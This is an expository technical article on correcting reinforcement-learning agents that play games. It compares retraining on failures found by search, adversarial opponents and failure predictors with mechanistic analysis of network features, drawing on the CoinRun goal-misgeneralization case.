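# Correcting game-playing reinforcement-learning agents: understanding the mechanism or retraining on failures

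## What it means to correct a game-playing agent, and two ways of doing it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, and the training algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers have long tested the method on games, which agents often play very well, but good play can hide a fault. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward in the game, and in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end of the level.

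The reward was correct, but going right and getting the coin earned the same score in training. A developer could correct this agent by finding out what the network responds to instead of the coin and changing that, or by training it further with coins in other places. Researchers have tried versions of both approaches on CoinRun, on mazes, and on agents that play Sokoban, chess, Atari games and Go. It is an open question how much the first approach adds to the second.

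### Policies, values and networks

The agent is a neural network. At each step it receives an observation, which in CoinRun is a small picture of the screen, and its policy turns that observation into a probability for each available action. The agent then picks its next move at random according to those probabilities.

Many agents also compute a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. Later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones:

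$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a common setting for CoinRun, a coin 100 steps away counts about 90 per cent as much as one the agent is about to touch. Since the coin is the only reward in the game, the value is in effect the discounted probability that the agent will finish the level.

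In actor-critic training, one part of the network, the critic, estimates value, and another, the actor, chooses moves. After each stretch of play, the algorithm compares how an action turned out with what the critic had predicted. Actions that turned out better than predicted become more likely in that situation, and those that turned out worse become less likely. The actor's training therefore depends partly on the critic's estimates, and a fault can be in either part. After training, an agent of this simple kind chooses its moves using only the actor, so a feature that raises the value estimate does not necessarily affect what the agent does.

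Agents that play from pixels usually have convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers called activations, one for each position. A channel with large activations wherever a coin appears would serve as a map of the coins on the screen. The next layer applies its own filters to those channels, and after several such layers, densely connected layers combine the results. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave their CoinRun agent five convolutional layers with 16 or 32 channels each. The network output ten numbers, a value estimate and a score for each of nine actions. The actor and critic of Langosco and colleagues' agent also shared one convolutional network.

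CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, meaning that the game builds each one at random, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised route and has to learn what a buzzsaw or a ledge looks like. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, which varied widely in layout but always had the coin in the same position. Calling a set of levels diverse is therefore of little use without saying which features vary.

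### A wrong goal or a missing skill

A capability failure is when an agent stops playing competently in unfamiliar situations, for example by dying or getting stuck. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still plays competently but pursues something other than what the reward was for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes this to a proxy goal that leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour afterwards.

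Langosco and colleagues made the distinction formal by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function $R$, the other as a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule with no goal behind it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities over the possible goals and the possible rules. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new situations but its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable outside small grid worlds. For CoinRun, they instead counted outcomes, treating dying or getting stuck as a capability failure and reaching the end of the level without the randomly placed coin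 as goal misgeneralization.

One agent can show both kinds of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the agent's view is then flipped upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. If the expert is instead replaced with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still gets around every obstacle, but it follows the bot and collects penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

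Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, and they provisionally define "capable" as "quickly tunable to do it well". If that is right, modest retraining should fix goal misgeneralization almost by definition, whereas fixing a capability failure may require teaching the network a skill it has never had. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal at all, so an agent with goal misgeneralization may not contain a wrong goal that could be found and replaced with the right one.

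Some faults fit the two categories less neatly. A strong Go program that loses to a strategy a beginner could beat is still playing to win, so its fault is closer to a capability failure, but it behaves very differently from an agent stuck in a corner.

### What counts as a correction

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, worked on image classifiers and set out what a repair should achieve. Given a faulty network $N$, a set $X$ of inputs that it gets wrong and a repaired network $N'$, they asked for four properties:

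- *efficacy*: $N'$ is right on everything in $X$
- *generalization*: $N'$ is right on inputs similar to those in $X$
- *locality*: $N'$ behaves as $N$ did on inputs unlike those in $X$
- *efficiency*: the repair does not take too long to compute

The first three also apply to games, as tests of whether a change is a correction. The fault must be gone, it must not reappear in situations that weren't used to make the change, and the agent must keep its other abilities. Efficiency concerns the resources needed to make the change, so it is better to treat it separately.

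All three tests are needed because a useless change can easily pass one or two of them. If an agent memorises where the coin is in fifty problem levels, it loses the fault only in those levels. Making the agent stand still would stop it from running past coins, but it would no longer be able to play the game.

Each test is also harder to define for a game-playing agent than for a classifier. An image has a correct label, but a move in the middle of a level usually has no agreed right answer, so the fault lies in a whole stretch of play and is naturally measured by how often it occurs over many levels. Changing the policy also changes which situations the agent gets into, so a corrected agent may run into problems that the old one did not survive long enough to reach. Requiring the agent to behave as before is too strict, since taking a slightly different path to the same coin does not make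 it worse at the game.

How strict the standard should be is debatable. The mildest version requires only that the agent keep the same average score on ordinary levels, but it can do so while failing levels it used to pass, if it passes enough new ones. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) sets a stricter standard for controllers of physical systems such as vehicles, requiring that a repaired controller still succeed from every starting position where it succeeded before. Few tests of game-playing agents could check every starting position, because a game like CoinRun can generate endless levels.

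These tests measure only behaviour, so a superficial fix can pass them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that an intervention on a network's activations can suppress the visible symptoms and leave the computation behind them unchanged. If the old computation still matters, the old fault should reappear in some situation, and the change would then fail the test of new situations. But the testers may not think to try that situation.

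### The two routes as procedures

The behavioural route treats the network as a sealed box.

1. Search for situations where the agent fails, whether by varying the levels, by starting play from dangerous positions or by training an opponent to beat it.
2. Work out what the failures have in common, at least well enough to produce more of them.
3. Retrain the agent on those situations, usually with ordinary ones mixed in so that it does not forget them.
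4. Test it on new situations of the same kind and on the old tasks.
5. Search again, this time against the corrected agent.

Könighofer and colleagues at Graz University of Technology did something close to this with Super Mario Bros. They took a reference run through the game, picked out its dangerous moments, tested the agent from those points, repaired the policy where the agent lost a life, and tested it again.

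Step 3 has a simple mathematical form in *RADIUM* (2024), a method for predicting and repairing robot failures. Let $\theta_0$ be the original parameters of the policy, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ the predicted failures, $J(\theta, \phi_i)$ the cost that a policy with parameters $\theta$ incurs in situation $\phi_i$, and $J^*$ the highest acceptable cost. Up to a weight $\lambda$ on the second term, and under a standard (Gaussian) assumption, the best repair minimises

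$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\theta,\phi_i)-J^*\right]_+ \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The subscript plus means that only costs above the acceptable level count. The first term penalizes the known failures, and the second keeps the policy close to the one that already worked. Neither term covers failures that nobody predicted. Whether the repair extends to those failures depends partly on how well the $\phi_i$ represent them and partly on chance.

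Retraining on failures also requires a failure to start from. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) states that its algorithm cannot proceed without an unsafe run of play.

The mechanistic route goes through the inside of the network.

1. Record the activations while the agent plays, and look for channels, or combinations of channels, that track something recognisable: a coin, a wall, a planned move.
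2. Form a hypothesis about how the network uses them. Feature attribution, which divides an output such as the value estimate among the features that produced it, can suggest one. So can a probe, a simple model trained to read a concept from the activations.
3. Test the hypothesis with a causal intervention: change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.
4. Edit the weights or activations so that the faulty computation no longer drives behaviour.
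5. Test the edited agent exactly as one would test a retrained one.

Step 3 matters, though it is easy to skip. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic only if it examines a network's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. They add that changing a behaviour by intervening is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism responsible for it. For example, a developer could plausibly make the CoinRun agent stop short of the wall by damaging any of a dozen parts of its network.

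Step 4 is the least proven. *Understanding RL Vision* edited an agent to remove abilities, as a check on the analysis, and left open whether editing could ever improve a model "rather than merely degrading" it.

A developer can also combine the two routes. If step 2 of the mechanistic route suggests that the network responds to the wall beside the coin, it may be simpler to retrain the agent on levels where walls and coins appear apart than to edit the network. An investigator can also use a batch of failures to choose which moments of play to examine. Another option is to build the agent so that its decisions pass through concepts a person can read. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses this approach to identify and then resolve a misaligned goal in an agent that plays Pong.

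### What is in dispute

People generally agree that understanding these networks would be good, but they disagree about whether locating plans and concepts helps correct an agent beyond what finding its failures and retraining on them achieves.

The main argument for examining an agent's internals is that two agents can make identical moves in every test level for different reasons. Barez and colleagues argue that without looking inside, one cannot tell such agents apart until one of them fails in use. On its training levels, for example, the original CoinRun agent behaved just like an agent whose goal was to get coins. One also cannot simply work out an agent's goal from how it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats predicting the goal from training as a research problem, and studies it in a deliberately simple setting.

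Among the sceptics, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They attributed this partly to the fact that the tools tend to explain a model's behaviour on a particular dataset. If every picture in the dataset has the coin against the wall, an analysis of those pictures may have the same blind spot as the training did. Barez and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to interpretability, concede that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is "largely untested". Their survey is mainly about transformers, the networks behind language models. That step is easier to test in games, where failures are easy to produce and count.

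The choice between the two methods depends largely on how hard the failures are to find. If a few random changes to a level expose the fault, they provide enough examples for retraining, and explaining the network is probably unnecessary. Evidence from inside the network could be very useful when failures are rare or of a kind nobody has imagined, provided that it reveals the fault before the agent fails.

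The two routes can be compared on precision, generality and the resources they require. Precision is how little a correction changes apart from the fault. Generality is how wide a range of new situations it works in, including, in games with an opponent, play against a new adversary trained against the corrected agent. The resources are computing, training data and people's time.

In theory, the two methods have opposite weaknesses. Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that retraining can change a network arbitrarily and introduce new bugs, and that fine-tuning on a small set of failures risks "drawdown", where the network loses what it had previously learned as it is trained to correct the failures. Editing one channel should disturb the network much less, but it changes only the computation that someone has located, and the network may have another way of doing the same thing.

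Of the three, the time and computing that a correction takes are the easiest to misjudge. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. An agent of that size can be retrained from scratch in a weekend, so a month spent studying the network's channels is justified only if it produces something that retraining would not have. For an agent that took months to train, studying the network could be the faster option.

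## Finding the fault by searching for situations where the agent fails

Someone has to notice an agent's fault before a developer can correct it, and the usual test is bad at revealing faults. Testers run the agent on new levels from the same generator and average the scores. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that this measures average performance and gives little information about the worst case. The CoinRun agent scores well on any number of levels with the coin at the far right, and an agent that fails once in 100,000 levels has an almost perfect average.

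The methods in this section search for failures without looking inside the network. They differ mainly in how much of the search a person has to do.

### Changing one factor by hand

The simplest procedure is to list what stayed the same in every training level, change one item on the list, play a few hundred levels, and compare the agent's failure rate with its rate on unchanged levels. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in CoinRun, and Shah and colleagues did it when they replaced the expert bot. Because only one thing has changed, the comparison also gives some evidence about the cause of the failures, which the more automated methods usually don't.

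This method requires a game that the tester can edit and a suspicion about what to edit. It can't find a fault that depends on a factor nobody listed, and it easily misses faults that appear only when several factors change together. If ten factors each have one alternative setting, changing them one at a time covers only 10 of the 1,023 possible altered versions.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) automate part of this work in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A person states which value of each setting makes the task hardest. In Super Mario, for example, more enemies and pits make it harder. The algorithm gives priority to those values and spreads out the other tests by placing each one as far as possible from the nearest earlier test. If a setting runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test goes at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour,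 and the one after that at 0.5. When there are several settings, the algorithm chooses their values one at a time, and at each step it compares the new test only with earlier tests that are similar on the settings already chosen.

The method includes the even spread because agents don't always fail on the hardest levels. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent passed a difficult version of a task and failed an easier one. In their own experiments, some agents' failures formed solid blocks in the space of settings, and others were isolated points. Guessing which settings are difficult can locate only the blocks. The method needed less than half as much testing as random testing did. That is useful when failures are fairly common, but when they are rare, the method still needs a very large number of tests.

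### Optimizing the environment

A program can choose the levels itself if it can describe each one as a list of numbers, such as the positions of the walls. It then searches for the level on which the agent does worst:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\pi, x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of levels the program may build, and $R(\pi, x)$ is the total reward the policy $\pi$ collects on level $x$. The expectation averages over chance in the game and in the agent's moves. A common method is evolutionary search, which runs the agent on a batch of random levels, keeps those with the worst results, changes them slightly, runs the agent on the new versions, and repeats.

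In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched over the structure of 3D mazes that an agent sees from a first-person view. Agents had recently reached human-level average performance on this task, but the search found mazes where they failed to reach the goal at all. Some of those mazes were surprisingly simple, so difficulty doesn't explain the failures.

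The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures. This suggests that the cause lay at least partly in something the agents' training had in common. If so, the training levels may be a better place to look than the weights of any one network. Developers could also save money by searching for bad mazes with a cheap agent and then trying them on an expensive one.

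A search for levels that minimise the agent's reward can simply pick mazes where the goal is walled off. The search therefore has to exclude unsolvable levels or maximise regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* builds a regret-maximising search into training. If the agent, a mouse in a maze, has learned to ignore the cheese, the search can move the cheese.

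The search also needs the agent to do measurably worse on some levels than on others, or it can't tell where to look next. Lin and colleagues observe that a well-trained agent's results often don't show such differences. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful test ends with exactly the same reward, so a near failure scores the same as an easy success.

Playing out every candidate also takes a lot of computation. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several search methods on a simulated parking agent, with 50 runs each. MDPFuzz, which runs every candidate in the simulator, found an average of 0.5 new failures, the same as random testing. Fifty runs is few for a search that learns only from its own runs, so MDPFuzz might have done better with thousands.

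### How many random levels a rare failure takes

Suppose that an agent fails on a random level with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent levels is $(1-p)^n$, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

If an agent fails on average once in 100,000 levels, a tester would need to run it on 299,572 levels to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing 100,000 levels gives a 63 per cent chance, and testing 10,000 gives less than a 10 per cent chance.

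Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents very similar to this example in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing and started each episode from a different pose. The median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, a tester would need roughly 330,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

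A directed search reduces the number of levels needed by raising $p$, which is now the failure rate on the levels the tester plays. If the agent fails on one in a hundred of the levels the search picks, 299 levels are enough.

### Predicting which levels will fail

Searching for failures is difficult because someone has to know where they are likely to be before seeing any. Uesato and colleagues solved this problem by using data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed much more often.

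1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, how far training had got, how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the agent's actions, and whether the episode ended in failure.
2. Train a small network on these records to estimate the probability of failure, $f(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the starting situation and $\theta$ describes the version of the agent.
3. Draw a large number of random starting situations, score them all with $f$, and play only the one with the highest score.
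4. Repeat step 3 with a new draw until the agent fails.

To see why weaker agents help, suppose that the true failure probability is a product, $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ is the difficulty of the situation and $h$ is the weakness of the agent. If an early version fails a hundred times as often as the final one, it supplies examples for learning $g$ a hundred times as fast. The records contain little information about $h$ for the final agent, but an error in $h$ multiplies every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking used in the search. Real agents don't fit this equation exactly, and Uesato and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

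In the humanoid task, the search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it needed 5, compared with 1,000. The median speed-up across agents was 3,100-fold in the humanoid task and 198-fold in the driving simulator. With a 3,100-fold speed-up, the agent that fails once in 100,000 levels would fail on about 3 per cent of the levels played, and the tester would need to play 96 levels instead of 299,572.

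The search saves time by scoring situations without playing them. In the humanoid task, each round scored 10,000 starting poses, so 33 rounds covered 330,000 poses, more than random testing would have needed on average. But scoring takes very little time, so the search found a failure in 6 minutes, after 70 minutes spent training the predictor, while random testing took an expected 77 hours. Scoring 100,000 poses per round reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from 33 to 11.

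Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting positions that had caused failures in training, most recent first. This is far easier to set up, and it often did much better than random testing. For one of the humanoid agents, though, it found no failures, presumably because the agent had learned to handle those poses but still had the underlying weakness.

A directed search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than a random one. If an agent passes 300,000 random levels, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 levels of that kind. Passing 96 selected levels supports no such conclusion unless the predictor is good. Uesato and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by selecting situations with a probability that depends on $f$, instead of always taking the top one, and then correcting for the selection:

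$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ failed and 0 otherwise, $p_X$ is how often the situation occurs normally, and $q$ is how often the search selects it. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail. For the humanoid, estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time took 15,000 runs with this method and 510,000 with random testing. If the predictor badly underestimates the chance of failure in some situations, a limited number of runs will still often give too low an estimate.

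The method needs a training log and a final agent that fails in much the same ways as earlier versions of it. It can't find a kind of failure that never occurred in training, so it suits rare lapses in a skill the agent mostly has. It would not have found the CoinRun fault, because the log would contain no failure of that kind.

Later researchers developed the idea into complete testing tools. One, INDAGO, trains a predictor on the settings in which the agent failed during training, and *FairTest* (2026) reports that it detected 50 per cent more failures than the previous best method. Xu and colleagues went further by predicting the whole episode. Their program uses the step-by-step training log to train a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and do next. Given a new situation, it generates several imagined episodes and scores the situation by how likely they are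 to end in failure. It then runs only the highest-scoring situations in the real simulator.

Xu and colleagues tested this on parking, a simulated humanoid and a driving task called DonkeyCar, using ten world models together and again allowing 50 real runs. The best version found an average of 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures on the three tasks. The best earlier predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference on the humanoid was not statistically significant. These agents failed in 1.4 to 12.8 per cent of ordinary situations, making them far less reliable than Uesato and colleagues' humanoids. The results therefore show that a better predictor finds more failures when failures are fairly common, but not how well the method works for an agent that fails once in 100,000 levels.

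Xu and colleagues also point out a weakness in earlier comparisons, which assumed that the final agent would produce the same outcomes as those recorded during training. When they reran the logged parking situations with the final agent, the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent, because the agent had since learned to handle many of those it had failed.

### Training an opponent

In a game with two players, the most dangerous part of the environment is usually the other player, and a tester can train one specifically to beat the agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, did this with simulated robots. They froze the agent under attack, the victim, so that it no longer learned. From the opponent's side, a frozen victim is just another part of the game's rules:

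$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

$T$ gives the next situation from the current one and both players' actions, $a_\alpha$ is the opponent's action, and $a_v$ is the action the victim's policy $\pi_v$ picks. The opponent therefore faces an ordinary single-player problem, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve by rewarding the opponent for winning. The tester has to be able to play against the victim as often as necessary, but needs to see only the victim's actions.

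In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against earlier versions of its opponent, a method intended to make it robust. An ordinary trained blocker won 47 per cent of games against it, and the new opponent won 86 per cent. The new opponent never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Training the new opponent took less than 3 per cent as many time steps as training the runner had, or about 8 hours on four processor cores.

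A person would be unlikely to think of this strategy. Random play would probably not have revealed it either, because blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1 per cent of games. The method later exposed a fault in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the opponent that had been beating it, that opponent's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. They then trained another opponent against the corrected runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. It used a different strategy, lying down so that the runner tripped over it. The first correction may therefore have removed one fault and left another, which would have gone unnoticed without a second search.

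The search gives only a lower bound on how badly the agent can lose, so failing to find a winning opponent doesn't show that none exists. Its success also varied between games. In a sumo game where a player who falls over loses at once, the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked very well against one victim but less well than ordinary play against two others. Training an opponent only to win also doesn't reward it for exposing faults that don't make the agent lose, and the method can't be used in a single-player game like CoinRun, which has no opponent to train.

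### What the search leaves out

However good its algorithm, a search covers only the factors it is allowed to vary. If a program can rearrange CoinRun's ledges and enemies but not the coin, it can run for years without finding that the agent ignores the coin. Someone has to add the coin's position to the factors being varied, and then a few dozen random levels are enough to reveal the fault. The search can't vary everything, because a larger space takes longer to search and contains many failures that don't matter, such as those on levels no player will ever see.

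Many failures can also come from very few faults. On DonkeyCar, one version of Xu and colleagues' search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33 were exact repeats of failures already in the training log. They excluded repeats from their main results and grouped the remaining failures by how each run unfolded. They acknowledge that these groups are only a proxy for distinct faults and causes. They didn't test whether retraining on the failures improves the agent.

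A failure also doesn't identify its cause. Further experiments on behaviour can narrow it down. Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing the part of its input that gave the opponent's position. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the opponent that had been beating it, so seeing that opponent must have been causing the falls. But the experimenters had to think of that explanation before they could test it, and the result doesn't show what the network computes when the runner sees an opponent lying on the ground.

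The CoinRun failures are similarly ambiguous. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level might be heading right, heading for the wall, or following something else that always accompanied the coin in training. Whoever builds new levels for retraining has to decide which of these to separate from the coin, and more examples of the same failure won't help them decide.

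## Finding the fault with feature attribution: the CoinRun agent

A developer can also look for a fault by examining the network while it plays ordinary levels. Hilton and colleagues did this with their CoinRun agent in 2020 and published the trained network. Another team later checked whether that network had the coin fault, so we can compare the 2020 analysis with how the agent behaved.

The agent had trained for about 2 billion time steps on levels that always ended at the coin. It sees one 64×64-pixel picture at a time and has no memory, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner of the picture, whose shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

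### Dividing the value estimate among features

Attributing a value estimate to pixels shows which parts of the picture it comes from, but not what the network detected there. Hilton and colleagues instead attributed the value to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found channels that responded to recognisable objects. Attribution to this layer therefore shows both the type of object and its position.

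The value function is $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $x$ is the picture, $A(x)$ is the activations at the chosen layer, and $F$ is everything the network does after that layer. A simple method multiplies each activation by the gradient of $F$, which measures how much the value would change if that activation changed slightly. This goes wrong when an activation's effect levels off. For example, if $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$, raising the activation from 0 to 3 adds 1 to the value. But a small change near 3 makes no difference, so the gradient there is 0 and the method gives the activation no credit.

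The method of integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole path from zero to the actual activations:

$$\left(\int_{0}^{1} \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so it averages 1/3, and the attribution is $1/3 \times 3 = 1$. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, which would give 0.9 here.

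The exact attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. Activations with positive attributions raise the estimate of the agent's chances of finishing the level, and those with negative attributions lower it. The total depends only on the endpoints of the path, but how it is divided among the activations depends on the path itself. Hilton and colleagues used a straight line from zero because it worked well in practice. This is one reasonable way to divide the total, and other choices could give different attributions.

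The layer has 32 channels at every position, which is too many to follow in a video of the agent playing. Hilton and colleagues reduced them to a few features with non-negative matrix factorization:

1. Sample a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and compute the attributions for each one.
2. Put them in a table $M$, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel. The method can't handle negative numbers, so enter the positive and negative parts as separate rows, without their signs.
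3. Find two smaller tables with no negative entries such that $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a feature, meaning a weighted combination of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each feature in each row of $M$.
4. Find the pictures and positions that activate each feature most strongly, cut out those patches, and have a person name what they show.

Most of the features were close to single channels. Factorizing the activations instead can pick out channels that respond strongly but have little effect on the value. In one example, the four features were labelled as buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The researchers built an interface that overlays each feature on the game in its own colour and shows the network's outputs and chosen moves alongside.

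The labels depend on a person's judgement. Hilton and colleagues also tried generating artificial pictures that activate a channel as strongly as possible. This method works well on image classifiers, but here it produced featureless clouds of colour. Patches from real play are much easier to recognise, but they show only the strongest responses, and only in situations that came up during play. For one feature, the label "coin" was incomplete. When the researchers examined that feature separately at each position, they found that it also responded strongly to a white square in the top left corner, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed.

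### The failures and value errors it explained

The agent failed about 1 in every 200 levels. Hilton and colleagues went through some of these failures step by step and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In a third, it fell short of a platform that had dropped below the edge of the picture during the jump.

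An unlucky random choice of move was often part of the explanation. So was the lack of memory, which suggests correcting the agent by giving the network a memory. But the researchers chose the examples by hand, and they didn't compare their explanations with those of someone who had watched only the replays. A careful viewer can see a buzzsaw disappear behind an enemy, so it is unclear how much the attributions added.

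They were more clearly useful for finding errors in the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues looked for moments when play went unusually well or badly compared with what the critic had predicted. They measured this with generalized advantage estimation, which the training algorithm also uses:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l}) \,\right]$$

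The bracket compares the critic's estimate at one step with the reward that followed plus the estimate at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, later differences count less and less. An extreme result means that something unexpected happened or the critic's estimate was wrong.

At one such moment, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one time step. The attributions showed that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent for one step because the network had mistaken the crouching grey-blue agent, set against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so a replay alone would not have revealed them.

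The explanation of the false buzzsaw is incomplete. Most of the features in that picture had both substantial positive and substantial negative attributions, which Hilton and colleagues couldn't explain well. They also found that in unusual pictures like this one, much of the attribution often belonged to none of the chosen features. They suggest this happens because the factorization gives every picture equal weight, so rare ones have little influence on which features it finds. That is a drawback when looking for faults, which may appear mainly in rare pictures.

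### The coin fault

The interface showed a coin feature that raised the value estimate, but this did not mean the agent was trying to reach coins. In 2021, the team that had moved the coin in its own experiments ran the same test on the published network. The agent ignored the coin and continued to the right unless it happened to run into the coin, as the team's own agent had.

The analysis had therefore explained failures in one level out of 200 and missed a fault that appears as soon as the coin is moved. Hilton and colleagues were not looking for a wrong goal, and they analysed ordinary levels. They tested their account of buzzsaws and enemies moving left by editing the network to blind the agent to each, but they didn't do this for coins. An agent blind to coins would probably have kept finishing ordinary levels, which would have strongly suggested that the original agent was not following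 the coin.

Replying to the 2021 results, Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also pointed out that the test had changed more than the coin's position. The published network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from a later version of the game that lacks the speed squares. The mismatch makes attributions from those levels harder to interpret. It probably doesn't explain why the agent ignored the coin, because the team's own agent had trained on the later version and ignored it too.

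### What the critic and the actor had learned

The 2021 team also ran Hilton and colleagues' attribution tools on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When the team repeated the factorization on those levels, it found several features whose example patches showed coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but no clear coin feature. It called the results somewhat inconclusive.

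Hilton questioned the team's use of the altered levels both to select the features and to compute their attributions. If the coin feature had a weaker effect on those levels, the factorization might not have selected it, and any value it still contributed would not have shown up in the attributions. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then computing their attributions on the altered ones.

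Hilton added that a real drop in attribution could have two causes. The coin feature might respond less to a coin that is away from its usual place, or it might respond as before but have less effect on the value. He thought both were probably happening. Anyone who wanted to edit the network would need to tell them apart, because the first arises in the layers before the feature and the second in the layers after it.

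Langosco and colleagues avoided having to choose features by measuring the critic's output directly. They compared its average value estimate with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also made pixel-level attribution maps from the gradient of the value estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The wall seemed more important to them, but they could not tell from the maps whether the coin also mattered somewhat. The signs of the attributions were often hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value.

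Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for it or simply moving right. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had been steering the agent towards the positions the critic rated highest, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which gives 95 per cent confidence that it would stop less than about 3 per cent of the time.

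Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right. The test doesn't rule out every other goal the actor might have, and the agent never encountered the area beyond the wall in training. But the test shows that the actor's behaviour did not match the critic's estimates.

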